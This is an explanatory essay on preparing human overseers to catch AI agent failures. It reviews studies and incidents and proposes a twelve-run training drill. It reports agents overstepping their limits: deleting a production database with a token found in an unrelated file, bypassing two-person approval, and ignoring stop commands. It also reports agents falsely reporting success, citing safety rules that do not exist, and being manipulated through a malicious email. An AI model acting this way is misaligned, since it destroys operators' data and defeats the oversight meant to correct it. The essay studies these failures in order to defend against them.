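*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

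In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and background in AI.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped. But this was not a training experiment. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, and someone who knows the answer is harder to mislead. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice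 scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

Cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of rounds against 45.1%), but this may be only weak evidence that they weren't just ignoring the AI. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting advice if they didn't switch answers, and the number of rounds they analysed is about what you would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already right.

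The results give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu some support. Cadets switched in 6.5% of cases when the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when it came from a person. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant.

### Learning about errors and living through them

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have exposed people to AI errors in training, shown them that they had been misled, and later tested whether they could catch new errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* only proposes training doctors in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice.

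Studies of AI literacy lessons have mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. But a 2025 preprint that Aru co-wrote is titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines a different problem, in which a chatbot repeats a user's mistake back as advice. Teaching people about AI and prompting improved the advice, but users' errors still got into it.

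Adding a practice case to a lecture doesn't guarantee that people learn to judge AI advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted such a session with 185 medical students, who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led debriefing, which could show students whether the chatbot had helped or misled them.

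Merely seeing errors does change how much people use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool get one, three or five of ten diagrams wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

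If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids fell by much less than the tool's apparent value did. People had to write their own prompts, so those who had seen only one error may have bid low because they doubted themselves. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and someone who uses a tool less after seeing it fail may be no better at spotting its next mistake.

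Exposure to errors can even do harm. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. All the students had practised the rule, which was to see which colour was more common. Half of them then classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample and right about the rest. The students received no feedback on their answers.

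Without the AI, the students who had used it still made more mistakes on that kind of sample than the others. They had seen ten AI errors in training and had learned to make the same error themselves. The Berlin students who trained with missed faults, by contrast, found out about every miss. An exercise that lets trainees approve an agent's bad command and never tells them it was bad could leave them worse overseers than before.

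## AI agents: what overseers miss and what drills exist

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company called Railway hosted the database.

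PocketOS and Railway have both published accounts of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours afterward, before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane was an angry customer and Railway had a product to defend, but their accounts agree on most of what happened.

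### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway one command, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

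| Moment | Could a person have noticed? | Could a person have intervened? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS creates the token and stores it in a file | Only by checking what the token allowed | Yes, by not leaving it where the agent could read it |
| PocketOS relies on backups that go when the volume goes | Yes, from Railway's documentation or by rehearsing a restore | Yes, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere |
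| The agent meets the credential problem | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, by pausing the agent |
| The agent looks for a token in unrelated files | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, by stopping the agent |
| The agent sends the command | Only if it had to ask first | Only if it had to ask first |
| Railway deletes the volume | No | No |
| The database is missing | Yes | Only Railway could get the latest data back |

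Neither account records whether anyone was watching the agent or how long it searched for a token. The search was probably the best chance to stop it. A course could teach people to recognise an agent searching for credentials outside its task as a warning sign, though the sign is easier to spot in hindsight.

The command itself would have been a harder test. It contained the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's alphanumeric ID, but nothing that marked the volume as production. An overseer who believed the agent was working on a test copy might well have approved it.

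When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that such explanations are often inaccurate and are a poor substitute for records of what an agent did. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history. Deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the rule didn't quite cover it, and a written rule couldn't have blocked the command anyway.

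Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, restored a three-month-old backup, and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Retellings usually leave this out and end with the backups destroyed. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

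A drill could have helped PocketOS before the agent did anything. If staff had rehearsed losing the volume, they would have found that their newest usable backup was three months old.

Better training would still have protected PocketOS less than a technical change. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those commands, which protects customers whether or not anyone is watching. Narrower tokens might have helped less than expected. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, while Crane complains that tokens could not be limited by operation. If both are right, a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

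### What 695 reported incidents show

Wang and colleagues put PocketOS in a category called "no timely intervention", for visible failures that nobody has a real opportunity to stop before they take effect. They put 60 of 695 incidents in this category.

The 695 incidents all became public, so they are very different from a sample of agent tasks. The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched by product name, tag and title, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept those in which a deployed agent had caused real harm through its interactions with people. Their definition of "agent" was broad and included chatbots, and in 453 of the incidents a person took part at each step. Only the other 242, in which the AI took the lead, resemble the work of an autonomous agent.

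| What went wrong | Person involved at each step (453) | AI took the lead (242) | All (695) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) | 152 (22%) |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | 60 (9%) |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | 42 (6%) |
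| Nobody could properly undo or correct the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) | 42 (6%) |

An incident can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added together. The jump from 1% to 22% in the second row makes sense, because an agent that acts by itself can finish before anyone reacts. But Wang and colleagues don't draw conclusions from differences between the counts, because the counts reflect what gets reported. A deleted database, for example, is more likely to make the news than a subtly wrong spreadsheet.

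The collection also has gaps. The researchers checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in total. More importantly for training, a failure that an overseer catches in time usually doesn't become an incident, so the figures can't show how often overseers succeed or what share of failures they miss.

### How people oversee agents at work

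People seem to do much of their oversight before and after an agent runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched the agent work. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often because of a rough sign, such as the run taking unusually long. Some found that the agent didn't recover after they corrected it, so they stopped it and started again.

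The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical of people who now hand over longer tasks. In Anthropic's usage data, some people appear to watch more closely.

Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, but an agent can depart from its plan, as in the PocketOS case. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though tests can miss faults such as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

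Reading the agent's own log can mislead people too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

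The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected. Still, a clearer display doesn't necessarily make people better at catching mistakes. In the earlier tests, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

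Sometimes an agent's answer looks fine even though its process was wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be close to average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

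The lead researcher had a quick check for another task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of their positions should show two lines moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and requires knowledge of flies, not AI. But the graph can look normal even when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame.

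Programming skill also seems to have mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so the percentages are imprecise. But the result is good reason to doubt that using agents every day makes someone a good overseer, or that a short course on agents can replace knowing how to program.

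### Failures people forget

Overseers may not remember every kind of failure they have experienced, so training based only on what they recall may leave some out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, then surveyed 73 people who used agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds. The survey also showed people written examples, and for every kind, at least one person said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it.

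People also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. Those who had experienced a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than those who hadn't. Exposure may teach people what to look for, but the same pattern could appear even if exposure does nothing, because people who are bad at noticing a failure won't know they have experienced it. The survey collected opinions about how easy failures are to notice and didn't test whether people could notice them.

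### What training can fix and what it can't

A trained person has a fair chance of catching a failure that leaves a visible sign and some time to act. The search for a token at PocketOS is one example, if someone was watching. Wang and colleagues describe another, in which an agent made by Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic that let in the people it should have blocked. The flaw reached more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Anyone who had tried to log in with an account that should have been refused would have found it.

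Other failures need limits that work without anyone's attention. Nobody can read, understand and stop a command that takes nine seconds to destroy a database. In another incident, someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left, too late for an overseer watching the log to stop it. Permissions could have kept the agent away from most of the records, and a compulsory pause could have given someone a chance to refuse.

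A pause only works if the agent can't bypass it, though. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then deleted and recreated part of a service, which was down for about 13 hours.

A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It carried on until she reached her computer and shut it down, by which time it had deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem and made the right decision, so training her to be more vigilant wouldn't have helped. But a drill that tested the controls as well as the people might have revealed beforehand that the phone command didn't work.

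Passi and Singh argue that overseers need knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it and the ability to intervene in time. Training can supply much of the knowledge and some skill in using the controls. The companies that build and deploy the agent have to provide the rest, including enough time for the job and the authority to stop the agent.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

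*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is more pessimistic. It argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. People who let an agent do the work get less practice doing it themselves, so they become less able to judge it, and they also get used to approving it. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine gets better.

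The paper also describes a risk specific to AI. Developers often train systems on signs of human approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for sounding confident. That would make their mistakes even harder to catch. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened.

The claim that oversight erodes skill has more support, though much of it comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at catching defects. The study had only 36 participants, so it is weak evidence against the claim. Testing the claim properly would require following the same overseers for a year or two.

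Even if the argument is right, I think companies should keep human overseers rather than rely only on automatic limits. A limit stops only what its designer foresaw, and an agent that can choose its own steps will sometimes do something nobody foresaw. No permission setting would have caught the agent that measured one fly instead of the group, because it was allowed to do everything it did. It makes more sense to use automatic limits for actions that are fast or hard to undo, and trained people to judge whether the work is right.

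The paper supports keeping people in the loop and suggests ways to maintain their skills. Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI and practise judging AI output critically. Companies would also plant known errors in an agent's work, and an overseer who missed them would get a break, a change of task or more training. The paper warns that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. These proposals have not been tested as programmes. The paper is also not independent of the interview study and the fieldwork report, because Samir Passi is an author of all three.

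### Official guidance and existing exercises

The US government now recommends drills. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with what it calls "super intelligence" agents. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents.

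The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The PocketOS case would probably qualify, even though the agent was doing ordinary commercial work. The definition also covers implied limits, so deleting a database isn't exempt just because the company's rules mentioned only git. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. Near-misses could be useful for exercises because they include failures that someone caught, which public collections mostly leave out.

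The recommendation on drills, a single sentence, is that organisations should rehearse detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It doesn't specify how often, in what form or how to tell whether people have improved. The accompanying recommendations are more concrete. Organisations should give agents only the access they need, build ways to shut them down quickly, and agree in advance on what counts as an incident.

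Many existing exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two on AI security incidents in 2024 with other government bodies and companies. Participants mainly rehearsed how their organisations would share information and coordinate their response. This is useful practice for the hours after an incident, when someone has to decide whom to call and what to shut down. But the participants already know that something is wrong, so they get little practice at spotting one bad command among hundreds of good ones.

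The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says that, under the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for many uses, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system.

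The Act's "high-risk" category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside it, however much damage the agent could do. The Act also doesn't set a performance standard for trained overseers, so a company could perhaps comply with a course that has never been shown to help anyone catch a failure.

None of the studies of agent users described here compared people who had done a drill with people who hadn't. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment came closest, but every group in it received feedback. The case for drilling overseers of AI agents therefore depends mostly on evidence from operators, pilots and medical staff.

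## How to build an incident simulation for overseers of agents

The earlier cases differ in how people encountered failures and in whether the training helped them afterwards. In this table, a failure counts as announced if trainees knew it was coming.

| Case | Failures | Announced? | Varied? | Feedback? | Refreshed? | Did the training carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest course, Chicago | Experienced | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, to real arrests, but the study was not randomised |
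| Childbirth drills | Experienced | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yearly in Bristol | In some hospitals but not others |
| Newborn resuscitation, one-day course | Experienced | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Not at Haydom |
| Newborn resuscitation, weekly practice | Experienced | Yes | Little | Yes | Weekly | Probably, since fewer babies died |
| Standard airline drills | Experienced | Yes | No | Yes | Regularly | Poorly, when the emergency looked unfamiliar |
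| Mixed airline practice | Experienced | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | To a related failure in the simulator |
| Drivers told about a car's limits | Described | – | – | No | No | Unknown, but 28% crashed |
| Spacecraft operators who saw missed alarms | Experienced | No | No | Yes | No | To the same kind of failure, later that day |
| Baggage screening | Experienced | No | Yes | Yes | Constantly | Unknown for real weapons |
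| Phishing emails | Experienced | No | Yes | Only after a click | Monthly | Barely |
| Doctors' course on AI | Mostly described | – | – | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The cases in the table differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. Experiments that changed one feature at a time are better evidence. Spacecraft operators who had seen the automation miss faults did better than those who had only heard a warning, and pilots who practised with mixed failures did better than those who knew what to expect. But no case that used varied, unannounced failures has good evidence of better performance in real work. A simulation for overseers would have to combine features that nobody has tested together.

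### Design choices and the evidence for them

In the next table, "experiment" means researchers tested the idea on people supervising automation. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from another kind of work, and "judgement" means the choice rests on reasoning alone.

| Design choice | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The real oversight screen, with stop and undo controls that work | Analogy | In medical simulation, realistic decisions and cues seem to matter more than appearance |
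| Several kinds of failure | Experiment | Operators who had seen missed alarms still accepted wrong diagnoses |
| Many sound runs | Judgement | Trainees need practice at leaving a sound agent alone |
| Failures at unannounced times | Analogy | Pilots who practised unpredictable failures handled a new one better |
| Debriefing against the log | Analogy | Anaesthesia trainees improved with spoken feedback but not without it |
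| Short refreshers | Analogy | Newborn resuscitation skills faded less when staff practised often |

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so this research gives little direct help with designing the simulation's screen. The controls matter at least as much as the screen. Wang and colleagues found that when people regained control of a misbehaving system, they generally did so from outside it, through a second device or an administrator. In one case, police had to unplug a smart speaker that was blasting music at 2 am. An exercise with an ideal stop button would teach people to use a control that may not exist at work.

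A course should cover at least four kinds of failure: a wrong action, a problem the agent doesn't report, a false report of success, and work beyond the task. Google's Antigravity agent took a wrong action when it deleted a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache. OpenAI's Operator went beyond its task when it bought a dozen eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find cheap ones. Some failures develop too slowly for a single session. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to give away goods and cut prices to zero, until the business went broke. Trainees could practise on a case like that by reviewing a few sales records from each week.

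The exercise also has to give people time to think. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which may mean they were reading or reasoning. Packing in too many runs, or scoring people by how much they click, may discourage that kind of thinking.

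Refreshers are needed partly because the alertness that follows an obvious failure may fade quickly, as it seemed to in the same experiment. *The Institutional Window* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to schedule practice. In its model, people keep their skills only if they handle at least this share of cases themselves:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, γ is how fast skill erodes, and φ is how fast people learn from failures. If γ and φ are equal, people must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. No company would buy an agent and then do 99% of its work by hand, so people have to get the practice some other way. The percentages depend on learning and forgetting rates, which would be hard to measure, but it makes sense that people have fewer failures to learn from when an agent is more reliable.

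### Twelve runs of a database agent

The following exercise is the author's own untested illustration. A hotel-booking company uses an agent to maintain its database. The trainee supervises twelve runs in about 90 minutes, on the same screen that overseers use at work. The agent works on a disposable copy of the system with invented customers, so every control can have its real effect. The trainee can query the database, refuse a command, pause the agent, revoke its access and restore data. The trainee knows that something may go wrong, but not when or how often.

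| Run | Job | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuild a slow index | Sound |
| 2 | Delete expired login sessions | Sound, though the agent removes two million rows |
| 3 | Test last night's backup | **Failure:** the agent reports success, but the restored copy is empty |
| 4 | Add a column for loyalty points | Sound |
| 5 | Merge duplicate customer records | Sound; the agent asks about two unclear cases |
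| 6 | Refresh the sales summary | Sound |
| 7 | Archive old bookings | **Failure:** the agent deletes bookings that it has not archived |
| 8 | Replace an expiring password | Sound; the agent uses special access that the job allows |
| 9 | Archive old invoices | Sound; the agent notices a wrong count and corrects it |
| 10 | Compress old log files | Sound |
| 11 | Free up space on the test server | **Failure:** the agent also starts clearing files on the live server |
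| 12 | Remove an unused index | Sound |

Runs 2, 8 and 9 are sound but look suspicious, to test whether a trainee stops them unnecessarily. Run 9 is much like run 7, except that the agent catches its own mistake. The first refresher would include a problem that the agent doesn't report. Three failures in twelve runs is far more than an overseer will see at work, and the instructor should say so at the end.

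In run 7, the job is to copy paid bookings more than two years old to the archive and then delete them from the live database.

| Time (min:sec) | What the agent does | What the trainee can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Posts a plan | The plan matches the job |
| 1:10 | Counts 310,000 paid bookings over two years old | A number to compare with later ones |
| 2:30 | Copies 310,000 bookings to the archive | The numbers match |
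| 3:40 | Writes a delete command that selects bookings by age alone | The word "paid" is missing |
| 4:00 | Does a test count and finds 318,400 bookings to delete | This is 8,400 more than it copied |
| 4:20 | Writes that the counts match and that it will proceed | The log contradicts this |
| 5:00 | Starts deleting 20,000 bookings every ten seconds | The live total is falling |
| 7:40 | Reports that the job is complete | The report looks like one from a sound run |

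The extra 8,400 bookings are unpaid or in dispute, and the accounts department still needs them. To intervene correctly, the trainee must pause the agent before 5:00, compare the two counts and refuse the delete command. The archive copy is fine, so they should keep it and tell the agent to delete only bookings that appear in it.

Once the deletion has begun, the trainee has to use the pause control to stop it. The agent reads messages only between steps, and the whole deletion is one step, so a trainee who types "Wait, check your filter" into the chat won't get a reply until 7:40. Anyone who pauses late then has to repair the damage. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would erase today's bookings, so the trainee should load the backup separately and copy back only what is missing.

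Before showing the log, the instructor asks what the trainee thought the agent was doing at 4:00. The group then goes through the log with these questions:

- Which entry first showed that something was wrong?
- If the agent's statement at 4:20 had been true, what would the log have contained?
- Why did the agent write the wrong command, and why was it able to run it?
- Which single change would have prevented the loss, and how could we test that?
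- What would a pause have cost if the counts had matched?
- How could someone catch the same mistake in a job where the agent doesn't count anything?

### Why the debriefing has to trace causes

People who know that something went wrong may still change the wrong thing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to send on defence, and the other how many on attack. Players made up to seven decisions in each game, so a bad result could have come from any of several choices.

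The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them all at once and immediately. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive plan and delayed their attack, although attack timing mattered less. Players also tended to become more cautious overall after heavy losses.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. They inferred this from how people played and did not analyse what players said about the advisers. Players who delayed their attack may have blamed nobody and wanted to keep some aircraft in reserve. Either way, these players changed something that had little to do with the loss.

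An overseer could do the same after run 7. Someone who thinks the copying went wrong will watch the next copy closely and pay too little attention to the next deletion. Showing people their results doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this kind of mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 after participants saw their results.

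One way to test an explanation is to replay the run with a single action changed. *ReplayRCA* does this with AI agents that work in the back office of a simulated online shop. The software restores the shop to its state just before the chosen step, substitutes a new action and lets the agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the original action. The comparison matters because agents often succeed on a second try by luck. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random points without changing anything, the agents succeeded 28% of the time.

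In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer a proper email about compensation. Nine AI models proposed a better email, and with it the agent succeeded in at least four of five replays, up from one of five with the original. Another model proposed changing a refund the agent had made just before the email. With that change the agent failed all five replays, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

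A debriefing group could replay run 7 in the same way, because the instructor can restore the copy used in the exercise. A live system connected to outside services would be much harder to restore. A replay shows only where a different action would have helped, but that point may come long after the original cause.

It also seems wise to have trainees supervise a few more runs after the debriefing, because explaining a failure is a different task from catching one. GPT-6.1 Sol, an AI supervisor, raised the agents' success rate by 45 percentage points when it diagnosed failed runs afterwards, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs live. Three other AI supervisors showed no clear gap, and people may not resemble any of the four.

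### Where to find scenarios

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three groups of causes that a designer could use to write scenarios. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors arise in a particular job, such as an ambiguous request, too much access or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term refers to visible behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

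One task can produce several exercises. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error-handling code. The trainee would see the same request each time but need different evidence to find the fault.

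The designer can also change one cause in an existing scenario. In run 7, the agent had both counts but treated them as equal, which is a cognitive error. The software also let it delete bookings without comparing them with the archive, which is a system factor. In a new version, the agent could copy the right number of bookings but choose the wrong ones, an error that a trainee who had learned only to compare totals would miss.

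Published incident reports often lack the details needed to build a realistic log. EchoLeak was a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Public notices describe what happened but leave out information that would show why Copilot followed the email's instructions. A company's own near-misses are likely to be better material if it saves the logs, exact model version and tool records in time. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default.

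The twelve kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues identified are a useful checklist for finding gaps in a course. The count for each kind isn't a good guide to how often it should appear in the course, though, because the counts reflect what gets reported.

Simulations can also produce failures that nobody scripted. Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* describes a simulated drone mission with three AI agents whose goals could conflict. Some agents followed the agreed route but positioned themselves so that a teammate couldn't do its job, and sometimes cited safety rules that didn't exist. An overseer who checked only the route would have seen nothing wrong. Volkova reports no results with human trainees, so the paper can suggest scenarios but doesn't show that such training works.

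### Will the scenarios go out of date?

Agents change quickly, and as they improve, it gets harder to find failures to copy. *ReplayRCA* tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, but in 210 attempts the agent failed consistently on only three tasks, and none of those failures was stable enough to use. A weaker agent had produced 21 usable failures on a small subset of the same tasks.

Designers can script a failure instead of waiting for an agent to fail. They can also build scenarios around warning signs that will matter with any agent, such as deleting more records than it copied or using a password unrelated to its job. The broad kinds of failure may change more slowly than the details. When Wang and colleagues checked their search, they found 23 missed incidents, all of which fitted the existing twelve kinds. But those incidents came from the same databases and the same years,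 so they can't show how future agents will fail.

Pilots and spacecraft operators mostly improved at handling failures similar to those they had practised, so overseers will probably need new scenarios whenever their agents get new tools or new kinds of work.

### Will people just learn the exercise?

After one session, trainees may expect the same number of failures in the next, or learn to recognise staged failures. The number of failures should therefore vary between sessions, and some sessions should have none.

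Sound and failing runs also need to come from the same agent. In *ReplayRCA*, 18 of the 25 sound runs came from an agent that produced none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could in theory have judged a run by its style. *ReplayRCA* found no sign that the AI supervisors did this, but a person who trains every month might.

Software can easily make new versions of an exercise. The simulated shop in *ReplayRCA* generates new customers, orders and complications for each task, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. *AgentBnB* (2025) uses AI agents to run a cybersecurity tabletop exercise in a web browser. A small pilot with graduate students showed that this is practical, but it isn't evidence that the students would respond better to a real attack.

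It is good for people to learn some of the exercise itself. If they remember to compare the number of records copied with the number deleted, they can use that at work. But the company shouldn't judge their readiness by a scenario they have already seen.

### Will training cause needless stops?

A session with three failures and a dramatic debriefing could teach people to object to everything. Players in Parakh and Feigh's study became more cautious after heavy losses, and overseers might too.

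The best protection is to penalize needless stops in the exercise. If a trainee stops run 2, expired sessions should pile up and slow the booking site, and the debriefing should cover that stop as carefully as a missed failure. *ReplayRCA* deducts five points for every intervention, whether or not it helps.

People also need a milder option than stopping the agent. In many of the incidents Wang and colleagues studied, users had few options between letting a system run and shutting it off. In run 7, comparing two numbers takes seconds and a short pause does little harm, so instructors can encourage people to check often while still expecting a good reason before they refuse a command. This may not be enough to prevent false stops, so a company should count them before and after the course.

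### Is motivation the real problem?

Overseers may know how to check an agent's work but decide it isn't worth the effort. In an interview before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one person described accepting AI work unchecked as "more of a discipline problem." If that is common, teaching people how to check will achieve little.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, researchers at the Wharton School, have turned this worry into an economic argument. Careful checking takes effort, and it finds problems less often as the AI improves. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

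Suppose a careful check takes an overseer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the company pays the overseer a bonus for every job that ends correctly. If the agent makes an error in one job in ten, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. If the agent makes an error in one job in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $1,250.

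Yin, Su and Li prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) that any scheme that pays only for accuracy has this problem, including one based on random spot checks. They propose planting failures and paying people for catching them. If one job in 50 contains a planted failure, a $62.50 bonus for each catch makes the same $1 check worthwhile, however reliable the agent is. The company would pay an average of about $1 per job.

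In Yin and colleagues' model, people earn the bonus by giving the right answer. An overseer could earn it by stopping every job, so the company would have to either require overseers to identify the fault or reduce their bonus for false stops.

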